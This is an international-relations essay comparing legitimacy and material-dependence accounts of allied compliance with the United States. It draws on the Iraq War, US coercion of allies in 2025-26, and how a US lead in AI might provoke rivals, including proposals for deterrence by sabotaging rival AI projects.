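An effect of 15 percentage points on respondents' support for an intervention does not mean an equal effect on the chance that their government will help. Respondents risk nothing by answering a questionnaire, but a government may lose soldiers or an election if it sends troops, and it has to consider how Washington will react if it refuses.

Some research has surveyed people closer to the decisions. In 2023 Chu had a polling company ask 103 British members of parliament whether they would be more likely to support a humanitarian intervention approved by NATO but not the Security Council, or one approved by the Security Council but not NATO. Forty-seven per cent chose the first and 21 per cent the second. This was not an experiment, and members of a NATO country's parliament might favour NATO because it has the means to act.

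Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. The researchers varied the stated level of public support for using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Participants were more willing to endorse first use when public support was higher. This suggests that officials respond to public opinion even on decisions as grave as using nuclear weapons, but their choices were hypothetical, and they were responding to their own public's views on nuclear weapons rather than to its views of an ally.

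The strongest state's public could also restrain it. In *A Matter of Principle*, Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2025) asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention and randomly varied features such as whether the local population wanted it. Respondents cared about local consent, although the usual view is that Americans judge interventions by their cost and chance of success. This gives some support to Ikenberry's argument about open politics, since a president who ignores the wishes of people in another country may lose some approval at home. The experiment does not show that the loss would be large enough to stop him.

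Alliance treaties also appear to create a sense of obligation. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?*, by Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondrej Rosendorf, reports an experiment in which people in six countries were asked whether their armed forces should defend a state under attack. Respondents were more willing when their country had an alliance with the victim. The researchers varied the national interests at stake and the cost of intervening separately, so the treaty's effect was not just due to what it implied about either. The effect was largest in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia and China, and smallest in India and Brazil. This is evidence that a promise can itself increase support for defending an ally, at least among the public, though the experiment tested duties to an ally under attack, not acceptance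 of a leader.

A more direct test of legitimacy against dependence would vary both in the same experiment. Some Japanese respondents would read that the Security Council and NATO had approved an American operation, and others that both had rejected it. Within each group, half would also read that American troops would leave Japan if it refused to help. If approval still affected support among people who read this threat, we could conclude that legitimacy matters even when dependence is great. If the threat raised support to the same level in both groups, dependence would be the better explanation. The Japanese experiments described here varied approval but not American protection, so they show that legitimacy affects opinion but not how much of Japan's cooperation it explains.

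Self-interest alone does not seem to persuade the Japanese public to take part in a war. *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran*, from APARC, a research centre at Stanford University, reports a 2026 experiment on sending Japanese forces to the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil tankers. Average support was 2.00 on a four-point scale when respondents received no further argument. Emphasising Japan's energy security raised support somewhat, but most of the opposition remained.

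People can also remain willing to rely on the United States as their approval of it declines. In a Japanese survey by ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, the shares of respondents who considered relations with the United States good and who wanted a stronger alliance had fallen since February 2025, but trust that American forces would intervene had stayed roughly the same.

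## Two tests: the Iraq War and American policy since 2025

The surveys don't show what governments do when Washington acts without other states' approval. Two periods offer some evidence, because in each the United States dropped much of its restraint while keeping most of its power. In 2003 President George W. Bush invaded Iraq without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Since January 2025 President Donald Trump, in his second term, has used tariffs, doubts about American protection and claims to allied territory to extract concessions from friendly states. This conduct should have done the United States little lasting harm if the material account is right, but should have made allies less willing to help if the legitimacy account is right.

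### Four governments and the invasion of Iraq

The American lead was close to its peak in 2003, and Washington's declared policy had become more alarming. In September 2002 the Bush administration announced that it was prepared to attack states it suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction, alone if necessary, before they could use them.

*Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2005) attributes Germany's opposition to the Iraq War to an election campaign. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls in the summer of 2002 and needed to win back left-wing voters. On 26 August, Vice-President Dick Cheney gave a speech calling for preventive war and questioning the need to go through the United Nations. Schröder relaunched his campaign around opposition to the war and won. He went further than most critics of the invasion by refusing to support it even if the Security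 Council approved.

France kept its options open for longer. It helped to negotiate Resolution 1441 in November 2002, which threatened Iraq with "serious consequences" if it failed to disarm but did not explicitly authorise force. The French government readied its aircraft carrier and discussed a contribution of 15,000 soldiers with American commanders. In January 2003 President Jacques Chirac learned that Washington would invade regardless of what the UN weapons inspectors found. French officials then suggested that the United States go to war without asking for a second resolution, in which case France would voice its disapproval and stand aside. Bush turned them down because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed a Security Council vote for domestic reasons. France campaigned against the second resolution and threatened a veto only after Bush refused.

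Russia had money at stake in Iraq, which owed it about $8 billion and had offered the oil company Lukoil a contract worth some $12 billion if sanctions were lifted. President Vladimir Putin was reluctant to lead the opposition and joined it after Chirac convinced him that France and Germany would go first. He kept working with Washington on intelligence, nuclear arms control, Afghanistan and North Korea.

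On 5 March the French, German and Russian foreign ministers said they would not let a resolution authorising force pass, and China took the same position the next day. The United States and Britain abandoned the vote and invaded two weeks later.

The Turkish parliament's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from the north was closer to an accident. More members voted for the motion than against it, but nineteen abstained, leaving it three votes short of a majority of those present. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the army and the main opposition party had expected the motion to pass and were happy to let the governing party take the blame. *Soft Balancing in Turkish Foreign Policy* instead treats the refusal as a strategic effort to gain influence over the United States by denying it territory. But the government had asked parliament to approve the motion, which is hard to reconcile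 with that account, although some of the members who voted no may have seen their vote that way.

### What the opposition cost, and what it left alone

The immediate military setback was small. The equipment of the US 4th Infantry Division had been waiting on ships off the Turkish coast and had to go to Kuwait instead, so the division reached Iraq after Baghdad had fallen.

The lack of approval mattered more during the occupation, which was more expensive. T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, argues in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005) that this lack of approval led many potential allies to withhold troops. The United States also paid nearly all of its own costs in 2003, whereas Germany and Japan had contributed more than $16 billion to the UN-approved war that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of legitimacy,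 because Iraq had started the earlier war by invading a neighbour and threatening the oil supplies on which Germany and Japan relied.

Britain, the most loyal ally in 2003, later became harder to persuade. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria after a chemical attack, and many members cited Iraq. A year later the same parliament approved air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq, which the Iraqi government had requested. The 2003 war had evidently made members more sceptical, but they were still willing to fight alongside the United States.

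The opponents of the invasion avoided anything that would have reduced American military power. Germany let American aircraft use its airspace and the bases on its territory, and German soldiers guarded American barracks. France also opened its airspace. Two days into the war, Chirac vowed to block any resolution that let the United States and Britain administer Iraq, but in May France, Germany and Russia voted for a resolution that recognised the two countries as occupying powers.

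Defence budgets followed a similar pattern. Between 2004 and 2014 military spending as a share of output fell by 10 per cent in Germany, 12 per cent in France and 13 per cent in Britain. France did not look for a new alliance either. It rejoined NATO's integrated military command in 2009, 43 years after Charles de Gaulle had pulled it out. We find no hard balancing by any American ally in spending, alliances or bases.

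American popularity also recovered. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States rose from 31 per cent in 2008 to 64 per cent in 2009, and the French share rose from 42 to 75 per cent. America's lead in power, which Wohlforth would credit for the recovery, did not grow between the two surveys, taken on either side of a financial crisis. Barack Obama had replaced Bush, so the recovery probably owed more to a change in American conduct, or at least in its tone, than to American power.

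### Balancing or ordinary disagreement

Some scholars saw the dispute over Iraq as the start of wider balancing against the United States. In *Soft Balancing against the United States*, Pape (2005) argued that major powers were already in its early stages, and that their soft balancing could prepare the way for hard balancing if Washington kept waging preventive wars. He wanted the United States to renounce such wars as a general policy.

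Paul set out three conditions under which states choose soft balancing. First, the leading state's conduct worries them but does not yet seriously threaten their sovereignty. Second, that state provides economic benefits and security that they cannot easily replace. Third, it cannot easily retaliate, because their opposition is indirect or does not challenge its military position. Under these conditions, a veto in the Security Council is attractive because it carries little risk and may deprive an intervention of legitimacy.

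Paul found an earlier case of soft balancing in Kosovo. In March 1999 Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution to halt NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and lost by twelve votes to three. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO, but then helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept terms. He concluded that soft balancing had failed to prevent the war but had influenced the settlement, which left Kosovo formally part of Yugoslavia.

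Brooks and Wohlforth objected that scholars were applying the term "balancing" to almost anything that annoyed Washington. A government might oppose the United States to protect its trade, deal with a local danger, win an election or stop a policy it thought foolish. They counted its action as balancing only if it was responding to the concentration of American power and the danger that power posed to its security. They therefore looked for measures that seemed likely to constrain the United States significantly, and for governments willing to sacrifice something they valued to achieve this.

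By that standard, Russia's ties with China were a better candidate than the votes on Iraq, because Russian arms sales made China stronger. But Brooks and Wohlforth attributed the sales mainly to Russia's need to keep its arms factories running. Russia sold India more advanced weapons than it sold China, and the 2001 treaty between Russia and China contained no promise of mutual defence.

They also proposed a way to tell balancing from bargaining. If European governments wanted stronger forces to protect themselves from American power, an American withdrawal would give them less reason to arm. If they wanted a larger say in how to handle terrorism or a crisis in the Balkans, it would give them more.

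Brooks and Wohlforth make the stronger argument about motives in 2003. A French government that feared American power would hardly have prepared to join the invasion, or offered to stand aside while the United States occupied an oil-rich country. But they define soft balancing as a response to a direct threat to a state's security, whereas Paul expects it when the threat is still limited. Part of their evidence therefore refutes a claim he did not make. Paul's definition, however, is too broad. If a government can balance without feeling directly threatened or giving anything up, it is hard to distinguish balancing from ordinary diplomacy.

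The French preparations also bear on legitimacy. If Chirac was sincere, the United States could have had 15,000 French soldiers by waiting for the Security Council. That would have been a large gain from restraint, and it would not have depended on France fearing anyone. Germany is a counterexample, since Schröder would have refused to take part even with the Council's approval.

Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, argued that most countries had little reason to balance against the United States, however much they criticised it. American strategy threatened only a small number of regimes and terrorist groups, and most other countries shared Washington's aims in the war on terrorism or had no direct stake in it.

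Later events mostly supported the sceptics. Jervis (2019) recalled in *Roundtable 10-29* that the invasion had led people to expect balancing, which did not happen. Russia may be the exception. *Korolev* considers its foreign policy under Putin to be hard balancing, even though the world was still militarily unipolar. Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine did more to oppose American aims than its votes in 2003. But they were also attempts to dominate its neighbours, which Russia might have made even if the United States had been weaker.

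Soft balancing also occurred before the United States was the only superpower. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American governments tried to end frequent American interventions in the early twentieth century by creating international norms against them. The United States withdrew its marines from Haiti in 1934 and accepted the principle of non-intervention without reservations in 1936. Diplomatic opposition can therefore coincide with a change in policy, although this change took more than thirty years and the United States had its own reasons to end its occupations.

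If Lieber and Alexander are right that other states stayed calm because American power did not threaten them, those states should become less calm once it does. Nobody could test this in 2003, but in 2025 the United States began to make demands on its own allies.

### American demands and the first responses

*The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026, *Foreign Affairs*) describes American policy under Trump as an effort to come out ahead in every transaction, with allies as well as rivals. All great powers exploit others at times, but Walt sees a new willingness to squeeze close partners and to use their need for protection as leverage in trade disputes.

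| Date | American action | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariffs on almost every country, soon reaching 145 per cent for China | China imposes 125 per cent and restricts rare-earth exports, while most others negotiate |
| June 2025 | Demand that NATO members spend 5 per cent of output on defence | NATO agrees to reach 5 per cent by 2035, but Spain says it will spend much less |
| July 2025 | Threat of a 30 per cent tariff on the European Union | The EU accepts 15 per cent on most of its exports |
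| July 2025 | An extra 40 per cent tariff on Brazil over the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro | Brazil refuses to intervene, and a court convicts him in September |
| August 2025 | Tariff of 50 per cent on India | Prime Minister Narendra Modi visits China, then reaches a deal with Washington in February 2026 |
| October 2025 | Threat of a further 100 per cent tariff on China after it widens its rare-earth controls | Both sides suspend their newest measures for a year |
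| 3 January 2026 | Seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas | China and Russia condemn the raid but do little else |
| 17 January 2026 | Threat of tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland | They refuse to give way, and Trump drops the threat four days later |
| 28 February 2026 | War on Iran, alongside Israel | Spain refuses the use of its bases, and Britain allows only limited use |

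Some governments gave in and others refused, so each side of the debate can pick examples that support its view. It helps to look at what the governments that gave in actually promised.

The European Union's concessions look largest in the headlines, but its joint statement with the United States, published on 21 August 2025, says only that by 2028 the EU "intends" to buy $750 billion of American energy and European companies "are expected" to invest $600 billion. The EU cannot order private companies to do either. It lost more definitely when it accepted a 15 per cent tariff while promising to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. Walt writes that European leaders took these one-sided terms in the hope of keeping Trump's support for Ukraine.

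Japan promised $550 billion of investment and South Korea $350 billion. South Korea's pledge equals almost a fifth of its annual output and Japan's about an eighth, while the European figure is around 3 per cent. The pledges differ in kind, so the comparison is rough, but the two countries that depend most directly on American troops offered the most for their size. South Korea protected itself by limiting its cash payments to $20 billion a year. At that rate, the $200 billion it promised in cash will take ten years to pay, several years longer than Trump will be in office.

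China made no such promises. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and the magnets that contain them, which manufacturers need for cars, aircraft and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. When China announced wider controls in October, Trump threatened higher tariffs, then agreed to a truce when he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Walt adds that the administration shelved sanctions on a Chinese ministry that it blamed for a hacking campaign.

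The contrast between China and the allies supports the material account. China had less goodwill in Washington than any of them, but it could do more damage and got better treatment.

### Two readings of the same year

In *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026), published in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Walt's essay, the Indian foreign-policy analyst C. Raja Mohan drew the bolder conclusion that the world is still unipolar. Washington has imposed heavy tariffs, intervened in other countries and brokered peace talks, and no state or bloc has mounted a credible challenge. China and Russia have resisted on select issues, while the Europeans have "wilted and caved". In his view, talk of a multipolar world has even helped the United States by giving it an excuse to drop the responsibilities of leadership while keeping the power.

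Walt thinks the same policies will fail because the world is no longer unipolar. China is now an economic and military peer, so other states can turn to it instead. He also argues that coercion undermines itself. If Trump keeps threatening to withdraw protection but never does, allies will stop believing him, but if he does withdraw it, he loses his leverage. Washington also has to negotiate separately with dozens of countries and check that each keeps its word. Walt cites Trump's 2020 trade deal with China, which never bought all the goods it had promised to buy. By the economist Chad Bown's count, it bought less than 60 per cent of them, though the pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall.

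The two essays disagree less about coalitions than their titles suggest. Walt writes that the United States "is not about to face a vast countervailing coalition". In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, a January 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, he did say that nobody should be surprised by how the world was reacting to Trump's threats. But he forecasts a gradual loss of American influence, as states reduce their dependence on the United States and make arrangements with its rivals.

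Mohan's definition of a pole is somewhat problematic because it mixes resources with leadership. He requires a pole to project military power across the world, but also to anchor alliances, shape norms and provide public goods. These requirements exclude China, but the United States would also begin to fail them if it stopped providing public goods and disregarded its alliances, even with all its wealth and weapons intact.

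Walt expects a backlash but is vague about when ("maybe not today, maybe not tomorrow"), so his forecast is nearly as hard to refute as Waltz's was in 2000. His mechanisms are easier to test, since we can check whether allies stop believing threats and whether they pay what they pledged.

Greenland is the hardest case for Mohan's argument. Trump had repeatedly said he wanted to annex the island, a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a NATO member. In January 2026 Denmark and seven other European countries sent a few dozen soldiers there to prepare, they said, for Arctic exercises. Trump threatened all eight with tariffs of 10 per cent, rising to 25 per cent in June, that would last until they agreed to the island's sale. They refused. The EU prepared to bring back suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament froze its approval of the previous summer's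 trade deal. On 21 January Trump withdrew the threat and said he would not use force.

We cannot be sure that European firmness changed his mind, because American share prices had fallen sharply the day before. But the Europeans, who had accepted a bad trade deal six months earlier, refused to give up territory, which suggests that there was a limit to what America could obtain through their dependence on it.

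India shows the limits of Walt's argument. He treats Modi's trip to China in August 2025 and Putin's visit to Delhi in December as reminders to Washington that India had options. Two months after Putin's visit, Modi reached a trade deal that cut the American tariff on most Indian goods to 18 per cent, and Trump said India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. India's hedging with China and Russia may have helped it bargain, but it did not replace access to the American market.

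### Rearmament, trade and other causes

European rearmament is the most visible change of the period, but it began before Trump returned to office. Only three NATO members spent 2 per cent of their output on defence in 2014. By 2024, the alliance expected 23 of its 32 members to do so. Russia's seizure of Crimea and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine explain most of that increase. Walt makes the same point, mocking NATO's secretary-general for giving Trump all the credit.

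Spain and Poland offer limited evidence that proximity to Russia has driven rearmament more than distrust of the United States. Spain's government has been among Trump's sharpest European critics, but the country is far from Russia, and it rejected the 5 per cent target, saying that about 2.1 per cent would be enough. Poland, which borders both Ukraine and Russian territory and has been much friendlier to Trump, already spends more than 4 per cent.

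Washington also asked for the increase. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours withdrawing troops from Europe, describes a bargain in which the Europeans promised to spend more and the United States kept its forces in place. On this reading, the Europeans made the 5 per cent pledge to comply with an American request. To the extent that governments were also preparing for an American departure, the increase still does not count as balancing under Brooks and Wohlforth's test, because the prospect of less American power in Europe made them want more of their own.

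How Europeans spend the money is more revealing. In May 2025 the EU created a €150 billion loan fund for joint arms purchases. At least 65 per cent of the equipment's value must come from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely associated countries. This rule does nothing to deter Russia in the short run, and it may delay deliveries. It makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on American suppliers, which resembles what Layne called leash-slipping.

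In September 2025 Denmark chose a French-Italian air-defence system over the American Patriot. A month later it announced the purchase of sixteen more American F-35 fighters, although the United States was claiming part of its territory. Denmark already flew the F-35, and switching to another aircraft would have taken years and cost far more. An ally that depends on American weapons may keep buying them long after it has lost trust in the United States, so arms purchases are slow to reflect a loss of consent.

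Trade agreements have the same problem. Walt cites new EU deals with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, and a nearly finished one with India, as evidence that states are reducing their dependence on the United States, but most of the work on them came before Trump's second term. The EU had been negotiating with Mercosur since 1999 and reached a political agreement in December 2024, and it finished its talks with Mexico three days before Trump's second inauguration. Walt lists the agreements with Indonesia and Mexico as signed, but they were still awaiting signature when he wrote. American tariffs probably helped the EU finish its talks with Indonesia and India, which had already dragged on for years before the tariffs.

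Canada gives clearer evidence because its policy changed direction. It sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, and Trump had spoken of making it the 51st state. Prime Minister Mark Carney set a goal of doubling exports to other countries within a decade. In 2024 Canada had imposed a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, in line with American policy. In January 2026 Carney went to Beijing and agreed to admit up to 49,000 of them a year at a tariff of 6.1 per cent, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm goods.

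Carney also had a domestic motive, as Schröder had in 2002. He won the April 2025 election partly by promising to stand up to Trump. But Brooks and Wohlforth accept that domestic opposition can count as balancing if it comes from fear of American power. German voters in 2002 disliked a war in Iraq, whereas Canadian voters in 2025 were responding to threats against their own country. The Canadian case therefore comes closer to soft balancing than anything in 2003.

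China's growth complicates comparisons between the two periods. In 2003 its economy was about a seventh the size of the American one, and it could not have forced a truce by withholding minerals or offered Canada much of an alternative market. If states now resist American demands more than they did over Iraq, that may be because resisting has become easier. Because the gap in power was smaller in 2025, the later period isolates the effect of reduced American restraint less well than the Iraq War does.

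### Compliance without consent

As both accounts had predicted, no hostile coalition formed in either period, and no great powers went to war with one another. Walt's theory of threats allowed for hard balancing if states came to fear for their safety.

Direct evidence of such fear came in December 2025, before the soldiers went to Greenland, when Danish military intelligence wrote in its annual threat assessment that the United States "no longer rules out the use of military force, even against allies". The deployment that followed was the closest American allies came to hard balancing in either period, but it involved a few dozen people and ended without a new alliance. By Paul's reasoning, a threat to a state's territory should push that state beyond diplomacy. Denmark was too weak to go far alone, and the threat faded before Denmark's partners had to decide how much to risk.

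The two accounts differed most over willing compliance, and the concessions of 2025 are poor evidence of it, because governments that make concessions under threat are yielding to what Hurd calls coercion. In 2003 Germany could refuse to fight in Iraq and suffer little more than a cold reception in Washington, whereas in 2025 refusal could mean a 30 per cent tariff or less help for Ukraine. More allies gave way in 2025, which shows how much they stood to lose by refusing but very little about whether they thought the demands were fair.

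Requests for help in the war with Iran are more informative, since the allies had less to gain from taking part. Spain refused to let American aircraft use the bases at Rota and Morón for the attack, and Trump threatened to cut off trade in response. Britain withheld its bases from the opening strikes, then allowed their use for what it called limited defensive purposes. In 2003 Germany opposed the Iraq War but opened its bases, while Britain sent 46,000 troops and Spain gave political support. Two governments are a small sample, and both had reasons to doubt that the war with Iran was wise. Even so, the United States had more trouble getting allies to open their bases than it had over Iraq, which fits the legitimacy account better than the material one.

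Public opinion moved in the same direction. According to Pew, favourable views of the United States fell by 20 percentage points or more between 2024 and 2025 in Canada, Mexico, Poland and Sweden. Walt cites a July 2025 Pew survey of 24 countries, in which eight viewed the United States more favourably than China, seven preferred China, and nine rated the two about equally. In Canada, 59 per cent named the United States as their country's greatest threat and 55 per cent as its most important ally. Many Canadians must have given both answers, and both are reasonable for a country in Canada's position.

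The domestic restraints Ikenberry describes worked slowly and only in part. Walt recalls that experienced advisers held Trump back in his first term, and that he replaced them with loyalists in his second. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The same day, Trump announced a temporary global tariff under a different law. Foreign governments could see that American courts were independent, but their countries' exports still faced tariffs.

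Whether the damage lasts will be a better test than anything that happened in the first year. After Iraq, European opinion recovered as soon as a new president took office. Walt expects a slower recovery this time, because allies could treat Trump's first term as an aberration but not his second. Some of the allies' responses will also be hard to reverse. Canada joined the EU's arms-loan scheme in December 2025, and the factories and weapons the scheme pays for will still be in use under the next president.

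## Whether an AI lead would make resistance futile or urgent

Governments may have found it easier to refuse American demands in 2025 than in 2003 because the gap in power had narrowed. A large lead in AI could widen it again. Several American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers expect superintelligence, which would far surpass people, to follow soon after.

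Wohlforth's argument about the 1990s relied on four features of the American lead. The lead covered every important kind of power, looked likely to last, belonged to a country separated from its rivals by two oceans, and was too wide for any rival to close soon. An AI lead need not have any of these features.

### The size of the lead in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, so the current gap may differ from the average.

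The gap between closed and open models is separate from the gap between countries, which measures how far behind China's developers are. A company keeps a closed model on its own servers, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the two gaps overlap, but a Chinese company can keep its best model closed and an American company can release a strong one openly. A government with chips but no leading AI company has to wait as long as the gap between open and closed models for something comparable.

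These counts in months are less exact than they look. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, a blog post, points out that companies release models in jumps, so the gap depends on whether one compares a lagging model with the leading model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth line through them all. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the average gap between open and closed models was 8 points and that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it takes about seven months to gain 8 points, not four.

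Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it found that the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. On Epoch's index, however, a lead of that size would be about three to four months of progress. One version of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored about 152, and 2.7 per cent of that is about 4 points. The two organisations' scales may not match, so the comparison is rough, but it makes their findings look less contradictory.

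The American lead in computing power is much larger, between five and seven to one on two estimates. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, estimates that American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 per cent. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China 15 per cent.

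America's advantage in chips has so far produced a lead of only some months in AI models, perhaps because copying a discovery takes less computing power than making one. The advantage could matter more if AI systems take over AI research, since the number of artificial researchers a country could run would depend on its chips.

### Testing the lead against Wohlforth's conditions

The American lead in AI is narrower in scope than the country's lead in the 1990s. *The Myth of the AI Race* divides the competition into four areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States leads in models and computing, but China could lead in the other areas, and the essay predicts an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity.

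Superintelligence might broaden the lead by speeding up every other kind of research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite an estimate that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. China has more factories, which may offset some of the advantage of inventing faster.

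Whether the lead would last depends partly on the pace of progress. If a new weapon takes three years to develop and both countries work at the same speed, a seven-month lead in AI means the rival gets the weapon seven months later. But if progress became ten times faster, as the estimate of a century's progress in a decade implies, seven months would bring as much progress as almost six years at the old rate. The same lag could then leave the rival's armed forces a generation behind.

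Whether resistance would be futile or urgent also depends on how easily others can copy the leader's models. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways to catch up quickly, including espionage, theft of a model's parameters, and distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up would be harder if the best systems depended on chips, data and expertise that a thief could not take. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares the pattern so far to a rubber band, because open models have repeatedly closed most of the gap within months. He thinks the future of this pattern depends on whether the leading companies can stop others from replicating their models cheaply.

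Distance would protect other states less than it did in the 1990s. Levy and Thompson argued that a navy seldom threatens another great power's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that advanced AI might allow devastating cyberattacks, new weapons, and influence operations inside other countries. None of these requires an army on the border, and a government could reasonably fear that they would bring it down. An American AI lead might therefore frighten distant states as much as a strong land power frightens its neighbours. Geography also works against the United States because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is much closer to China.

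A rival also has no clear sign that catching up is hopeless. In the 1990s any defence ministry could compare military budgets and count aircraft carriers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. Two governments may therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Wohlforth thought that a clear ranking discouraged challenges, and the ranking in AI is not clear enough to do that. The leading models are only months apart, so on the material account China has good reason to keep competing.

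### A lead that rivals can see coming

The American lead grew suddenly in 1991 because the Soviet Union, the state with the most reason to prevent it, collapsed. Other states had no decision to make about whether to resist. Rivals could see an AI lead coming, because companies announce what they are trying to develop, publish many of their results, and build data centres that satellites can photograph. A rival that expected to become permanently inferior would have time to act before that happened.

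Patell and Guest call the worst fear "trampling", in which the United States uses its advantage to threaten another country's survival. American leaders might not want to do this and might sincerely promise restraint. But the rival needs the promise to hold after the lead is complete, when the United States would gain most by breaking it. Political scientists have long treated such shifts in power as a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that these shifts can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and intentions.

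To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a leader and its rival divide benefits worth 100 a year for ten years, and the rival now gets 50 a year. If the rival attacks now, it can expect 40 a year but loses 100 once, for a total of 300. If it waits and the leader then dominates it, it gets only 5 a year from the second year on. Even if the leader gave it the full 100 this year, its total would be 145, so no immediate concession could make waiting worthwhile.

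A promise to give the rival 28 a year from the second year on would solve the problem if the rival could rely on it. Over the ten years, the rival would get 302 and the leader 698, whereas the leader would get at most 600 after a war. But once the lead is complete, nothing forces the leader to give 28 when it could give 5.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes the promise harder to believe. A penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. New leaders could also take over, or the current ones could become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. A government's good record so far is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power.

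However, a rival is unlikely to be certain that it faces domination. It may doubt that AI can give any state such power, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that Washington would use it to trample others. If it gives each of these steps an even chance once the previous one has happened, it puts the overall chance of domination at one in eight. In the example, waiting would then be worth about 449, compared with 300 for attacking. The rival would attack only if it put the chance of domination above roughly 49 per cent. If nuclear retaliation raised the losses from war from 100 to 300, it would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of domination before attacking.

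The historical record fits this reasoning fairly well. In *The Origins of Major War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that Germany went to war in 1914 largely because its leaders feared Russia's growth. But nobody had nuclear weapons in 1914. Soviet spies reported on the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and Moscow responded by building its own bomb and tested it in 1949. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Against a strong opponent, early resistance to a growing lead has more often meant racing to catch up than going to war.

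Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either the United States or China would attack the other over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage. They think an attack would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

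Private ownership of the companies may not reassure a rival much. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a faster and more open race could stabilize relations by reducing this uncertainty. Reducing it would help if states were likely to fight because they had misjudged each other. It would not solve a commitment problem, and could make one worse, since a rival with better information might conclude that it was about to lose its last chance to act. Miles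 Brundage, in the same collection, adds that speed itself encourages companies and governments to neglect safety.

### The proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hoped to turn the incentive to act early into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which resembles nuclear deterrence. If a state bids aggressively for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none should make the attempt.

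*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how such sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. The system would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could damage it.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that neither condition is likely to hold. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

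According to the essay, there is also no obvious threshold for sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is usually a clear event, while deterrence by sabotage threatens to punish technical progress, which comes in small steps. A government may sabotage a harmless project if it acts early, or act too late if it waits for proof.

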